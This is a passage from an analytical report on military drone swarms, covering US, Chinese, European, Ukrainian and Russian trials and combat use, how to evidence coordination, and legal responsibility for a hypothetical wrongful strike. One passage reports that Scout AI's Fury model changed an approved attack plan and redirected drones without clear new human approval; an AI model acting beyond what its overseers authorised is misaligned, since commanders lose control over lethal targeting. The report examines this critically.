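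*AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*, Scott's report for the defence publisher Janes, instead describes the fault as a failure to pass target updates between the weapons. The laboratory's account, which is first-hand and more specific, places the fault inside the weapons, after they had agreed. In Raft's terms, both bombs had committed the same order but neither carried it out. Better radios or more retransmissions might have helped if the updates had failed to cross from one bomb to the other, but they could not have fixed a fault inside the weapons.

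A group could detect this kind of fault if each navigation system reported the coordinates it was steering towards. The coordinating software could compare them with the plan and, if they differed, offer the target to another bomb. An acknowledgement from only the radio or the planning software does not confirm that the navigation system is using the planned coordinates.

The team corrected the software, checked it on real weapon hardware connected to a simulation, and flew again two months later, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* (2021). The laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021) describes the last flight, which took place in May.

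| Date | Bombs | New in this test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2020 | 2 | Choosing targets together in flight | Agreed on two targets, hit the fail-safe location |
| 19 February 2021 | 4 | A target that appeared during the flight; timed strikes | Assigned themselves to several targets and hit them at coordinated times |
| 25 May 2021 | 6, from two aircraft | A new target sent from the ground; two bombs timed to strike one location | All three objectives met |

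The third test showed the difference between orders and assignments more clearly than the first two. A ground station in the same radio network sent the bombs a new high-priority target, and they had to act on it regardless of the assignments they had worked out among themselves. The third objective was to extend the network to six bombs and the ground station.

Twelve bombs are a small sample, and the laboratory published no miss distances or message logs. It called the first test a successful demonstration, although neither bomb went to the target it had picked. That description was defensible because the test was meant to show that the bombs could coordinate, but "success" in other announcements may also refer to something narrower than reaching the chosen target. The Air Force had no plans to put the technology on this bomb. It cancelled flights that would have added networked decoys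 and moved the work to a simulation environment called the Colosseum.

### One lead drone and three followers

On 8 January 2026, soldiers at Camp Blanding in Florida launched four first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally steers using video from their cameras. One drone led the other three to a column of inflatable tanks, which exploded almost simultaneously. A defence official says in DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) that one operator commanded three types of drone through a common communication system. The test previewed Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme to develop groups of cooperating drones.

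The arrangement resembles drone 3 and its subordinates in the valley. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that the leader would "identify what needs to be hit", which made it sound like a controller that makes the decisions. But Auterion (2026), the company behind the software, announced that the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, while the software handled navigation, formation, keeping the drones apart and the final approach. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* also reports the company's statement that one person designated the targets. When DefenseScoop asked how the demonstration had used AI, the official didn't specify whether it had used any.

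A later demonstration by the same company suggests how a lead drone can "identify" targets that a person has chosen. A Bloomberg reporter watched it on a farm in Maryland, and InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) retells the report in Ukrainian. Five quadcopters took off in a V formation towards a working British Cold War tank. The operator enlarged the picture from the lead drone's camera, marked five patches of pixels on the tank, lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. Each drone locked on to its own patch and flew the last 200 metres by itself. The drones would have followed the tank if it had moved. They carried chalk instead of explosives and struck the tank's side one after another.

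The lead drone supplied the view, the operator chose the targets, and each follower needed only to be assigned a patch. With five drones and five patches, a numbered list would be enough to do this, without an auction or a vote. The account doesn't mention any messages between the drones after the button press, and the drones wouldn't have needed any. If the tracking runs on each drone, as the description implies, jamming in the final seconds wouldn't stop the attack, but it could prevent a recall.

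In the Maryland strike, the first impacts also threw up a cloud of red dust around the tank's side, where the remaining drones were heading. Dust can block part of a camera's view, so it may have made it harder for those drones to aim, and real explosives would raise far more of it. All five drones reached the tank, but whether each one hit its own mark isn't public.

A larger group of at least 20 drones flew with this software in a US exercise in the Pacific, according to Rozouvan's *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*. A picture from that exercise shows an operator marking four vehicles by the same pixel method, after which the drones attacked independently. The "hundreds" in the title is the number that Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says the design should support, not the number that have flown. Even a flight of hundreds would be little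 evidence that the machines could share out targets that nobody had marked for them.

### White pickups outside the boundary

The Pentagon set harder terms for the next Swarm Forge event, a week of tests in June called Crucible. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* summarises the requirements for companies. At least four drones had to operate at once, with software and aircraft from more than one vendor. Officials wanted the drones to assign roles among themselves under decentralised control, so that losing one wouldn't stop the rest. They also wanted the drones to navigate and communicate despite jamming, with "minimal operator intervention" but under "meaningful human command". The Pentagon conceded in the same document that the United States lacked both the inventory and the doctrine for massed robots.

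In June the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. According to a defence official cited by InternetUA, some drones from unnamed companies proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the permitted area. The official thought their software had fallen back on earlier training to recognise white Toyota Hilux pickups in a desert. The event's rules allowed drones to find and attack a target by themselves only after a human commander had confirmed the choice, and the commanders refused to confirm the pickups.

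Two checks had failed before the proposals reached a person. One was telling one pickup from another, which is difficult, and more training images may not make it reliable in a new landscape. The other was comparing a vehicle's position with a boundary, which is simple arithmetic. A signed mandate like the one in the valley would let ordinary software reject any target outside the area, regardless of the image recognition result, but it wouldn't have helped with a white pickup parked fifty metres inside the boundary.

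The refusals are good evidence that human confirmation can stop a bad attack. They are weaker evidence of how reliably it does so, because the official did not say how many proposals the commanders received or how long they had for each, and it is not known whether they approved any wrong ones. The commanders also had good reason to look for mistakes, because the test was designed to see whether the drones could recognise civilian vehicles.

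The Pentagon also wanted operators to be able to adjust the software's confidence thresholds during a mission, which could make results harder to compare. At a lower threshold, the software finds more of the real targets but also proposes more wrong ones, so an error rate measured at one setting doesn't apply at another.

By August the Pentagon had not found a company that could do everything it needed, and the official expected to combine several into a "team of teams". A person at another competing company said that getting the radios to work properly could be difficult. The official said it was also hard to fit enough computing power for AI on small attack drones. The Pentagon planned a third round for September, in which several drones would leave a single launcher.

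### Orders in plain language

An operator who marks targets on a screen can direct only one group of drones at a time. The Pentagon also wants a program, which it calls an orchestrator, that turns spoken or written orders into commands for many kinds of vehicle. In this report's terms it is an intermediate controller, though it may run on the operator's computer rather than on a machine in the group. On 13 January, the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offered up to $100 million in awards for an orchestrator. Competitors would go through increasingly complex sprints, and those that failed one would drop out.

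Breaking Defense quotes guidance for the companies that includes sample orders, such as "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". This order names the vehicles and a standard formation, so ordinary software could carry it out once speech recognition had transcribed the words correctly.

In a second, harder example, the vehicles must hold position, save their batteries and wait for further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The orchestrator needs Line Bravo on its map, a definition of a threat, and a rule for whose sighting is enough. If one boat detects the crossing while the others are out of contact, only part of the group will stop waiting. The order also omits what the vehicles should do if a threat crosses. A sergeant would probably infer this from earlier instructions. An orchestrator can ask the operator when the link is up, but otherwise it has to keep waiting or choose an action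 that nobody ordered.

Under the guidance, the orchestrator has to work with intermittent connections, and its display has to show the state of communications realistically, "preventing false assumptions of control". The display can show when each drone last made contact, which order it last acknowledged, and what it will do if it receives nothing more, but it can't always show whether an order arrived, as the two generals problem implies.

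Google was among the successful applicants to the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, but told the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports, based on records its journalists reviewed, that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The withdrawal does not show whether Google's system could have done the work.

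The organisers had planned to run the stages over about six months. On 19 November, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), based on that announcement, reports that the results will become public when the challenge is complete. The Pentagon did not name a winner or give a fleet size in the announcement. Nobody outside the programme can yet say how often the competing systems misread orders or what they did with ambiguous ones.

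Scout AI (2026), a Californian firm founded in 2024, has shown something close to what the Pentagon asked for. It released a film of its Fury model directing a ground vehicle and several drones. A commander stated the goal, and the model drew up a plan and waited for approval. It then gave each vehicle its task in natural language and tracked progress through the vehicles' video and position data. When one drone identified the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others. Finally, it assessed the damage.

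Giving the vehicles tasks in natural language suggests that they carry their own language models, which a larger model directs. Either Fury or the drone's own model could then match an order to the wrong place on the map. Scout AI also says that Fury reads each vehicle's documentation and writes structured commands in that vehicle's format. A structured command with coordinates leaves less room for error, and ordinary software can check it against the mandate before any vehicle moves.

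The commander in the film approved the first plan, but Fury adjusted it afterwards. The release describes a human "in the loop for supervision" but doesn't explain which changes, if any, needed new approval. If redirecting a drone to a newly found vehicle didn't need approval, the commander had approved a goal and a method but not that target. Scout AI says nobody scripted the run or steered the vehicles by hand. No outside observer has confirmed this, and the company didn't say how many drones it used or how many attempts it made.

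### Demonstrations in China and Europe

Chinese state television showed the country's Atlas drone system on 25 March 2026 and called it the first demonstration of the full process. In *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, an article in the state-owned *Global Times*, Liang (2026) lists a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. Liang doesn't say how many drones flew, how they divided their tasks or what the people in the command vehicle decided.

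The same article includes a more useful assessment from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence company. CETC claims that Chinese engineers have "fully mastered" formation changes, route planning and task allocation for large groups of fixed-wing drones. But it also warns that hundreds of drones flying together can look impressive without being effective in combat, and complains of duplicated projects and hype. It says that groups mixing different kinds of vehicle still struggle under jamming, that detection of small targets in cluttered surroundings needs work, and that tactics against an adapting opponent are still exploratory. It asks for more realistic drills. These admissions deserve more weight than the claim of mastery, because a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own field.

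The best-described European trial of 2026 was small. Soldiers from Australia, Britain and the United States flew drones over Salisbury Plain in England for three weeks, in near-continuous rain. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026), operators received areas of interest and launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises. Software divided each area among the drones, which scanned their parts and sent images to the operator's device. Lance Corporal Kai Smith, who operated drones in the trial, called it "a pretty simple AI software".

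Dividing a search area is easier than dividing targets because the whole area is known from the start, and two drones that cover the same strip by mistake waste only battery power. The trial's harder problem was recognising vehicles among trees. Soldiers and engineers retrained the recognition models on site through repeated rounds of identification and confirmation, and the three countries could exchange the retrained models. The trial ended with assessed missions, but the department published no scores.

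Retraining a model in the field makes its previously measured error rate out of date. When three armies exchange models, improvements spread quickly, but their drones also end up with the same blind spots. A second drone's agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than the operator might think.

Sweden presented a larger group in January 2025. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a video of ten quadcopters sending back footage from above snowy forest. The defence company Saab, which worked with Swedish government agencies on the control software, told Gosselin-Malo that one operator could assign tasks to one or more swarms, for instance from a mobile phone. The drones carried different sensors and radios. If only some of them can do a given task, allocation is harder than it was on Salisbury Plain. The video doesn't show how the software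 handled these differences.

### What a prepared range leaves out

These trials are artificial largely because of safety requirements. A test with live explosives needs cleared ground, so there are no civilian vehicles to confuse with the targets. Nathan Ecelbarger, whose association helped run the January demonstration, complained to DefenseScoop that restrictions keep many US bases from allowing such tests. The organisers also know where the targets are and which frequencies the drones use.

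Auterion called the Florida range a "contested, operationally realistic environment", but its announcement doesn't mention jamming, decoys or defensive fire. The jammer in Golden Horde's first test was a possible target, and the laboratory didn't report any effect on the radio link between the bombs. A planned loss of communications, as in CODE, is an easier test than an attack by an enemy who is listening. When testers switch off the operator's link, every aircraft loses it at the same moment. A jammer might leave the lead drone in contact with only one of its three followers, or let the link recover just long enough for half of a changed plan to get through.

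In the January test, three drones followed one leader. The Pentagon hasn't said what they would have done if the leader had been shot down before they had their targets. They might have picked a new leader, flown home or carried on towards the last known position. A trial could show how the group handles losses by removing a drone at a random moment, sometimes the leader, without warning the operators.

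A single success also fits a wide range of reliability. Suppose each of three drones has only a 60% chance of hitting its target, independently of the others. All three will hit in $0.6^3$, or about 22%, of runs. If a team makes five runs and releases the best one, the chance that it has a perfect run to show is

$$1 - (1 - 0.6^3)^5 \approx 70\%$$

There is no evidence that anyone selected the Florida film this way. But without the number of attempts, a viewer can't tell a drone that hits 60% of the time from one that hits 95%.

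The proportion of wrong target proposals depends on how many civilian and military vehicles are in view. For example, software that recognises 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 2% of civilian ones for military couldn't propose a civilian target on a range with only three tanks. Along a road with 10 military and 500 civilian vehicles, the same software would propose on average 9.5 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so more than half of its proposals would be wrong. OFFSET avoided the problem because its robots identified objects by printed tags. The June Crucible, which included parked pickups, is the only one of these trials known to have exposed such errors, and the public learned of them from an official who spoke anonymously.

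Several figures would let outsiders judge these systems, and the armies concerned have not released them:

- the number of attempts behind each demonstration, including aborted ones;
- the share of messages lost, and how long the group then took to settle on one assignment;
- the number of wrong targets proposed, and how many of those a person approved;
- the time an operator spent on each decision;
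- the group's results after losing its leader or a large part of its members.

Some of this secrecy has a military reason. An opponent who knew the level of jamming at which a group can no longer coordinate would know how powerful a jammer to build. There is less military reason to withhold the rate at which software proposes attacking parked civilian pickups, since that number would help an enemy much less.

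## Reports from combat

During eleven days of fighting in May 2021, an Israeli paratrooper company flew small groups of quadcopters over southern Gaza to spot rocket launches. According to The Times of Israel's *In apparent world first, IDF deployed drone swarms in Gaza fighting* (2021), each drone watched its own patch of land. When the drones detected a launch, other armed aircraft or ground units attacked the source. The company's commander counted more than 30 sorties.

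Defense Update, a trade publication, gives the fullest account of the unit. The army had converted it from a mortar company and equipped it with drones from Elbit Systems, an Israeli manufacturer. A command network compared the drones' reports with intelligence databases, and the unit assessed possible targets at its command post before choosing which to strike.

These accounts explain how the drones reported to people, but almost nothing is public about what the drones sent one another. The Times of Israel described them as all communicating with each other, though drones can split up a search without communicating if a planner assigns each one a patch before take-off. In Defense One's *Israel’s Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021), the analyst Zachary Kallenborn called the group a "true drone swarm", a term he reserves for drones that make collective decisions. But he wrote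 only that a few drones seemed to have coordinated their searches, and he found no sign that they chose whom to kill. Four years later he told The Wall Street Journal that drone swarms had so far been "more prophecy than reality". The Economist's *Stronger together* (2026) still calls it unclear how the Gaza drones communicated.

The Wall Street Journal also reported that the Israeli military seemed to have stopped talking about swarms after 2021, which some experts took as a sign of technical trouble. However, Lappin (2024) reports in *Israel orders Elbit UAVs for ground forces* that the defence ministry had ordered drones "capable of operating within seek and strike swarms". The order shows that the army still wanted swarms, but not that it had used them again.

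### Three drones and a trench

The best-documented case comes from Ukraine. In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that for much of the past year Ukrainian forces had attacked with small groups of drones running software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company. Analysts told the newspaper they knew of no earlier regular use of such groups in combat. The account relies on an unnamed senior Ukrainian officer and on Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko.

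A common operation sends one reconnaissance drone and two bombers against a Russian trench:

1. An operator sets the zone to search and gives the command to engage when the drones spot an enemy position.
2. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers to follow.
3. The drones settle among themselves when to release the bombs and which bomber goes first.
4. If one drone runs low on battery, for instance, the others adapt.

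The bombers are large quadcopters that can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench line, according to *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025).

The drones' equipment fixes most of the roles before take-off, since only two of the three carry bombs. The drones still have to agree on the order and timing of the attacks. A rule such as "the fuller battery goes first" would be enough, as long as each bomber has the other's battery level. If the link failed and both went first, they might collide or bomb the same stretch of trench. This is a much smaller problem than dividing ten targets among four robots, but the drones had to solve it near an enemy who jams radios. Flying close together helps, because a signal that only has to reach a neighbour is harder to jam.

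It is less clear what the operator sees before the bombs fall, which matters for who is responsible for the strike. Swarmer told The Wall Street Journal that a human ultimately decides whether to strike. But the human could order the drones to engage whatever position they find before they have found one. *Stronger together* describes the operator using the scout to find the target, which the bombers then engage automatically.

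The officer said that these missions now take three people (a planner, a drone operator and a navigator) instead of nine, a large reduction for a country short of soldiers. The smaller crew is little evidence of coordination, though, because an autopilot that let one pilot launch several drones in turn could reduce the crew almost as much.

The officer's unit had used the software more than a hundred times, typically with three drones. He said other units had flown as many as eight together, and Kupriienko said the company had tested 25.

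At one early stage, the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. The officer didn't say how many were flying or how Swarmer solved the problem, but the company's idea of a swarm makes such overloads likely. In *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, Kryzhanivska (2026) reports that Kupriienko defines a swarm as a group in which every member knows everything about all the others and can decide independently, without a leader. On a mesh that relays every report to every member, traffic grows with the square of the group's size, so going from three drones to eight increases it about sevenfold.

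Kupriienko gives 690 drones, split into groups, as the current maximum for one swarm. This is the system's limit, and no one has reported a flight of that size. Splitting the swarm reduces traffic, but if one drone in each group relays information to the other groups, the design has leaders again. Some Ukrainian analysts cited in *Stronger together* expect mature swarms of even tens of drones to take another two or three years, largely because mesh networks are hard to scale.

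### A hundred thousand missions

Kupriienko's figures for combat use are far larger than the officer's. In September 2025, he said in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* that soldiers had carried out more than 70,000 operations with the software. In a later statement, Swarmer put the total at more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024.

It would take 700 units like the officer's to reach 70,000. Some units may use the software far more often than his does, but most of these missions may also not have involved a group of drones dividing work. Swarmer doesn't define "mission" in its statement, so it might count a single drone that used the software to fly itself, or count three drones attacking a trench as three missions. The Wall Street Journal's sources also put the first use, for laying mines, at around September 2024, about five months later than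 the company does.

The best reason for caution about the 100,000 missions comes from Kupriienko himself, who said in the spring of 2026 that cooperative autonomy had not yet become widespread, and that Swarmer had spent the past six or seven months getting groups of ten or more small attack drones ready for operational use. The 100,000 missions are therefore more likely to be ones in which the software did something useful than ones in which drones coordinated with one another.

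Outside assessments of the Ukrainian record seem to contradict each other. In July 2026, Robert Tollast wrote for the British defence think tank RUSI, in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, that swarms "have not been used on any meaningful scale" on Ukraine's battlefields. Two months later, in *NATO Drones*, an article for the think tank CEPA, Fink and Westlake (2026) cited the 100,000 missions and urged NATO to catch up because Ukraine already uses swarm systems.

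Much of the disagreement is about what "swarm" means. Tollast uses it for groups of collectively intelligent drones that react to new situations by themselves, and uses "single operator, multi-platform" for one person controlling several machines. Fink and Westlake describe linked drones that divide tasks while one operator supervises them and confirms the target, which Tollast could classify as "single operator, multi-platform".

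Other writers define swarming differently. In Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), Artem Veselov judges a swarm by whether the machines can share information, reassign tasks, adapt to losses, work through jamming, and produce repeatable effects on a large scale. The last criterion concerns military importance, since two drones can divide a trench between them without having large-scale effects. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, are the strictest. They exclude groups that follow a leader and groups that one person controls, and they require drones to agree continuously on a shared picture. Their test would also exclude drones that divided their tasks by auction without a shared picture. Writing a month before the Swarmer story appeared, they reported no evidence of true swarming anywhere.

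| Definition from | What a swarm needs | Does the attack on the trench qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Fink and Westlake | Linked drones that divide tasks under one operator | Yes |
| Militarnyi | Shared information, reassigned tasks, large-scale effect | In part, but it is too small |
| RUSI (Tollast) | Collective intelligence and independent reactions | No |
| Kryzhanivska (quoting Kupriienko) | Every drone informed about all the others, no leader | Only if the group can lose its scout and carry on |
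| Bates and Quick | A continuously agreed picture, no leader | Nothing public shows that it does |

Commercial interests may also shape these definitions, since Fink and Westlake develop such systems and Bates runs a company that licenses software for maintaining a shared picture.

The accounts disagree less about the facts than they seem to. None describes a combat group larger than the eight the officer mentioned, and Veselov and Tollast both accept that Ukraine has some working coordination. It is still unclear how many missions involved two or more drones that redistributed work after launch. The public record supports a figure of somewhat over a hundred for one unit, based on one officer's word, and an unknown number elsewhere. Until Swarmer breaks down its total, Tollast's judgement about scale is the safer one.

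The Ukrainian government's most recent account, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026), describes a system that an assault battalion uses to deliver cargo. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software computes routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control in the last minutes. The ministry credits the system with doubling the battalion's deliveries within a month, but gives no starting figure. The drones don't have to agree on anything in this arrangement, and the ministry doesn't call it a swarm.

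Russia may have the same arrangement under a different name. The Institute for the Study of War cites a source in Russia's defence industry who claims that Russian forces have tested "swarms" in combat in which one operator switches between several drones while the others cruise.

Pasika, made by the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, goes a little further. *Stronger together* describes its drones navigating to an area on their own and circling there, communicating by radio, until they are told to strike targets the operator has identified. A National Guard operator said it had been highly effective against massed assaults that might have moved too fast for drones flown one at a time. Having several drones already overhead could explain that success, even if they exchanged only enough data to keep apart.

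### Coloured wings

The Russian V2U is a small winged drone that dives into its target. It carries a camera and enough computing power to search for targets by itself. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Russia has used it in groups of two to about six. Ukraine's military intelligence published details of the drone in June 2025 but didn't address whether V2Us cooperate. Much of the public evidence on that question comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who examines recovered drones.

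Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. By his account, they apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle, and then dived. He said that different colours painted on their wings helped them recognise one another and stay in formation.

Evidence from wrecks makes coordination by sight more plausible. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile networks. Those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system. Such a drone has no link for an enemy to jam, but its operators can't recall it. CSIS describes six or seven V2Us flying in a staggered formation, taking evasive action when air defences hit one, and regrouping. It says the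 role of the painted wings is an inference it can't confirm.

The dates weaken the best-known example, the attack on Velykyi Burluk. It took place in May, and V2Us that came down over the next two months still had modems, so the seven drones could have exchanged data by radio or been directed by an operator. The drones wrecked in autumn could not have had an operator directing them, but the only attack that CSIS describes in detail is the one in May.

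*Stronger together* instead describes the colours as setting the order of attack. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red one's target. This works like a fixed list of successors and has the same weakness, except that the problem arises when a drone loses sight of another rather than when a radio goes silent.

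Suppose red, orange and yellow drones approach three vehicles, and smoke hides the red drone from the orange one. Orange switches to the first vehicle, and yellow then switches to the second. But red is still flying, so two drones hit the first vehicle and none hits the third. Each drone has followed its rule correctly, but the group has wasted one drone, which may be acceptable if it lets the drones keep radio silence.

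Russia has also advertised a design with an intermediate controller, a large drone called Grom from the company Kronshtadt. Grom would direct up to ten smaller drones, reassign their tasks in flight and let another machine take over as leader. CSIS found no public evidence that anyone had fielded it, and the members of the Ukrainian military it interviewed couldn't confirm any use. Since Russia readily tries out half-finished systems in combat, CSIS takes the lack of evidence as a strong sign that the design never got past the concept stage.

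### Why large raids get called swarms

Russia regularly sends hundreds of Shaheds, long-range attack drones of Iranian design, against Ukraine in one night. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* counts such raids as a form of swarm that relies on numbers. Defenders have good reason to call them swarms, because their radar screens fill up and their interceptors run out whether or not the drones communicate with each other.

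Veselov separates three cases that can look alike from the ground. Drones may fly preset routes in a large salvo, follow a synchronised plan prepared before launch without communicating, or exchange information and change their assignments in flight. He places the Shahed raids mainly in the first group, because there is no public evidence that Shaheds divide targets among themselves or redistribute them after losses.

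Some Russian drones now form a network. UNITED24 Media reports that Gerberas, cheaper drones that Russia often sends as decoys, have carried mesh modems that let them exchange data and relay signals. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian Shahed and Gerbera drones form radio network for real-time control* (2025) quotes Beskrestnov on modems from captured Shaheds. He said the network sends data directly to Russia and lets people there control the drones in real time. Drones need a shared channel like this to reach agreement by radio, but its reported use here is to extend the range of human commands.

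In May 2026 another Ukrainian expert, Khrapchynskyi, made a stronger claim to RBC-Ukraine. He said that some drones in a Russian group scout, some relay signals and some counter Ukrainian aircraft, and that later drones avoid an area where earlier ones met a threat. If so, the group as a whole adapts. But each drone's role could depend on the equipment it carries, and people in Russia could send the new routes over the same network.

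Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025 caused a similar confusion. Ukraine struck air bases with 117 first-person-view drones positioned deep inside Russia. Tollast calls the raid "swarm-like" because of its autopilot and machine-vision software. Veselov credits eighteen months of planning and writes that the drones did not operate as a collective. These descriptions are compatible, because software that helps a single drone fly or aim doesn't make it coordinate with another.

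The number of drones in an attack also doesn't show whether they coordinated with each other. In March 2026, Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front. *Stronger together* suggests that swarms may have played a role, but several hundred pilots working from a common schedule could also have produced the same reports.

### What would show that machines had agreed

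Drones coordinate when one changes its behavior after launch in response to another, without a person telling it to. Evidence of coordination has to rule out both a plan made beforehand and an operator's order.

| Observation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| Many drones arrive together | Preset routes and times |
| A wreck contains a mesh modem | Relayed video and commands from a person |
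| A second drone attacks a lost drone's target | An operator's order, or a backup planned in advance |
| Matching logs from all the drones and the operator's station show a new assignment | Selective release or falsified records |

Losses provide the most useful test of whether drones reassign targets or follow a fixed plan. Suppose three drones each have one target, and defenders shoot down the drone assigned to the most important one. Under a fixed plan, nothing attacks that target. If the two survivors reassign tasks and each has an independent 60% chance of getting through, the target is still attacked in $1 - 0.4^2$, or 84%, of such raids. One raid would be weak evidence, but observers could tell the two apart after a few dozen if they could work out which drone had which target.

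Analysts might be able to tell from the wreck of a V2U what part it played in an attack. If the colours do set the order of attack, a drone with red wings was first in line. The missing modem rules out an operator. The software would be even better evidence. According to Espreso, analysis of downed V2Us shows that their code changes almost weekly. Analysts who can follow these changes could also look for code that recognises painted wings and the rule it triggers.

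Swarmer's drones are designed to exchange messages, and an officer has described them doing so, but a person is in contact with the group and could have made the choices. The only way to find out who made them is to check the logs, which probably exist, since Swarmer says its combat missions have generated terabytes of data. An outside examiner would need complete records of randomly chosen missions, from the operator's station and from every drone that survived. Ukraine has good reason to keep those records secret during the war, but it could let the examiner publish only the number of missions in which more than one drone flew and the number in which the drones changed an assignment themselves.

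## Human authority and legal responsibility

Investigators could use logs like Swarmer's to find out which person or machine made each choice in an attack. To decide who should be held responsible for a bad attack, they also need to know what the people behind it could foresee and control. A hypothetical strike in the river valley shows why that is hard to determine when several machines contribute.

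### A strike on the wrong truck

Suppose drones 4 and 5 now carry explosives and dive into their targets. The other three are unarmed, and drone 3 leads the group. At 14:20 the operator authorises attacks on rocket launchers on the north bank until 15:00. The operator doesn't approve each target, but two drones must agree on a target before an armed drone attacks it.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:31:05 | Drone 2 reports a rocket launcher near the ford, with 82% confidence. It is a well driller's truck loaded with pipes |
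| 14:31:20 | Drone 3 assigns the attack to drone 4 |
| 14:32:10 | Drone 4's battery runs low, so drone 3 gives the task to drone 5. It passes on the label and position but not the image |
| 14:33:30 | Drone 5 finds a truck at that position and reports a "match" |
| 14:33:31 | Drone 3 counts the match as the second drone's agreement and confirms the attack |
| 14:33:50 | Drone 5 flies behind the ridge and loses contact |
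| 14:34:15 | The operator opens drone 2's image, recognises the pipes and orders a stop. Every drone except drone 5 receives it |
| 14:34:40 | Drone 5 hits the truck and kills two civilians |

In drone 5's software, "match" meant only that a vehicle was at the reported position, but drone 3's software treated it as a second identification of a launcher. The group therefore passed the two-drone check with a single, incorrect identification, though no drone had malfunctioned.

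Four parties made choices that led to the strike. Suppose an investigation finds the following:

| | What they knew beforehand | What they could control |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The area, target type and time limit, but not what the truck looked like until 25 seconds before impact | How broad the authorisation was, within the commander's rules |
| Commander | A week earlier, the drones had labelled an irrigation truck as a launcher, and an operator had caught the mistake | Whether to use the group, and whether a person had to approve each target |
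| Developers | The maker of the camera software had warned that it confused long loads with launchers. Another company wrote drone 3's software and misunderstood "match" | The design and the warnings, but little after delivery |
| Procuring state | It had tested each drone, but never a reassignment in the middle of an attack | What to test, what to buy and which messages to require |

US policy limits what developers can control after delivery. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without government approval. Xiaodon Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon adopted a policy in January requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. It later took coercive action against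 the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. Developers are still responsible for defects and missing warnings, but a state that insists on deciding every use has a weak case for blaming the developer for the use it chose.

### What the law requires of the people involved

The main rules are in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never joined it but accepts the core of the three rules on attacks as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

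*Distinction* means that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. The law sets no percentage for how sure they must be, so the legal meaning of the 82% on drone 2's report depends on whether a reasonable person would have relied on it, given the warning about long loads and the traffic on that road.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The operator's authorisation covered every launcher in the area for forty minutes, so the operator had to weigh harm to people who might not have arrived yet. That may be possible on an evacuated riverbank, but it is much harder on a road that farmers use. Coordination failures can also cause disproportionate harm. Lost messages led simulated robots to visit a target twice, which only wasted energy, but a second strike on a launcher that is already burning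 could kill rescuers for no military gain.

The rule of *precautions* requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. The operator tried to cancel as soon as the mistake became clear, but the image had been in the group for over three minutes before any person looked at it. Sending the image with the reassignment would have required only one more message. An investigator could reasonably ask the people who designed and approved the message format why they left the image out.

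A breach of these duties isn't automatically a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, the crime of attacking civilians has to be intentional. But in *Galić* (2003), the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough, though negligence could not. On these facts, probably nobody committed a crime. The commander came closest to recklessness because of the earlier mistake with the irrigation truck, but one error that an operator caught is weak evidence of it.

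### Why command responsibility stops at the machine

Military lawyers use "command responsibility" for a specific rule, under which superiors answer for crimes that their subordinates commit. Under the Rome Statute, it applies to a military commander when three conditions hold:

1. Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime.
2. The commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing it or about to.
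3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent it, punish it or refer it to the authorities.

The Additional Protocol's version of the second condition is narrower. It requires that the superior had information that should have led to that conclusion.

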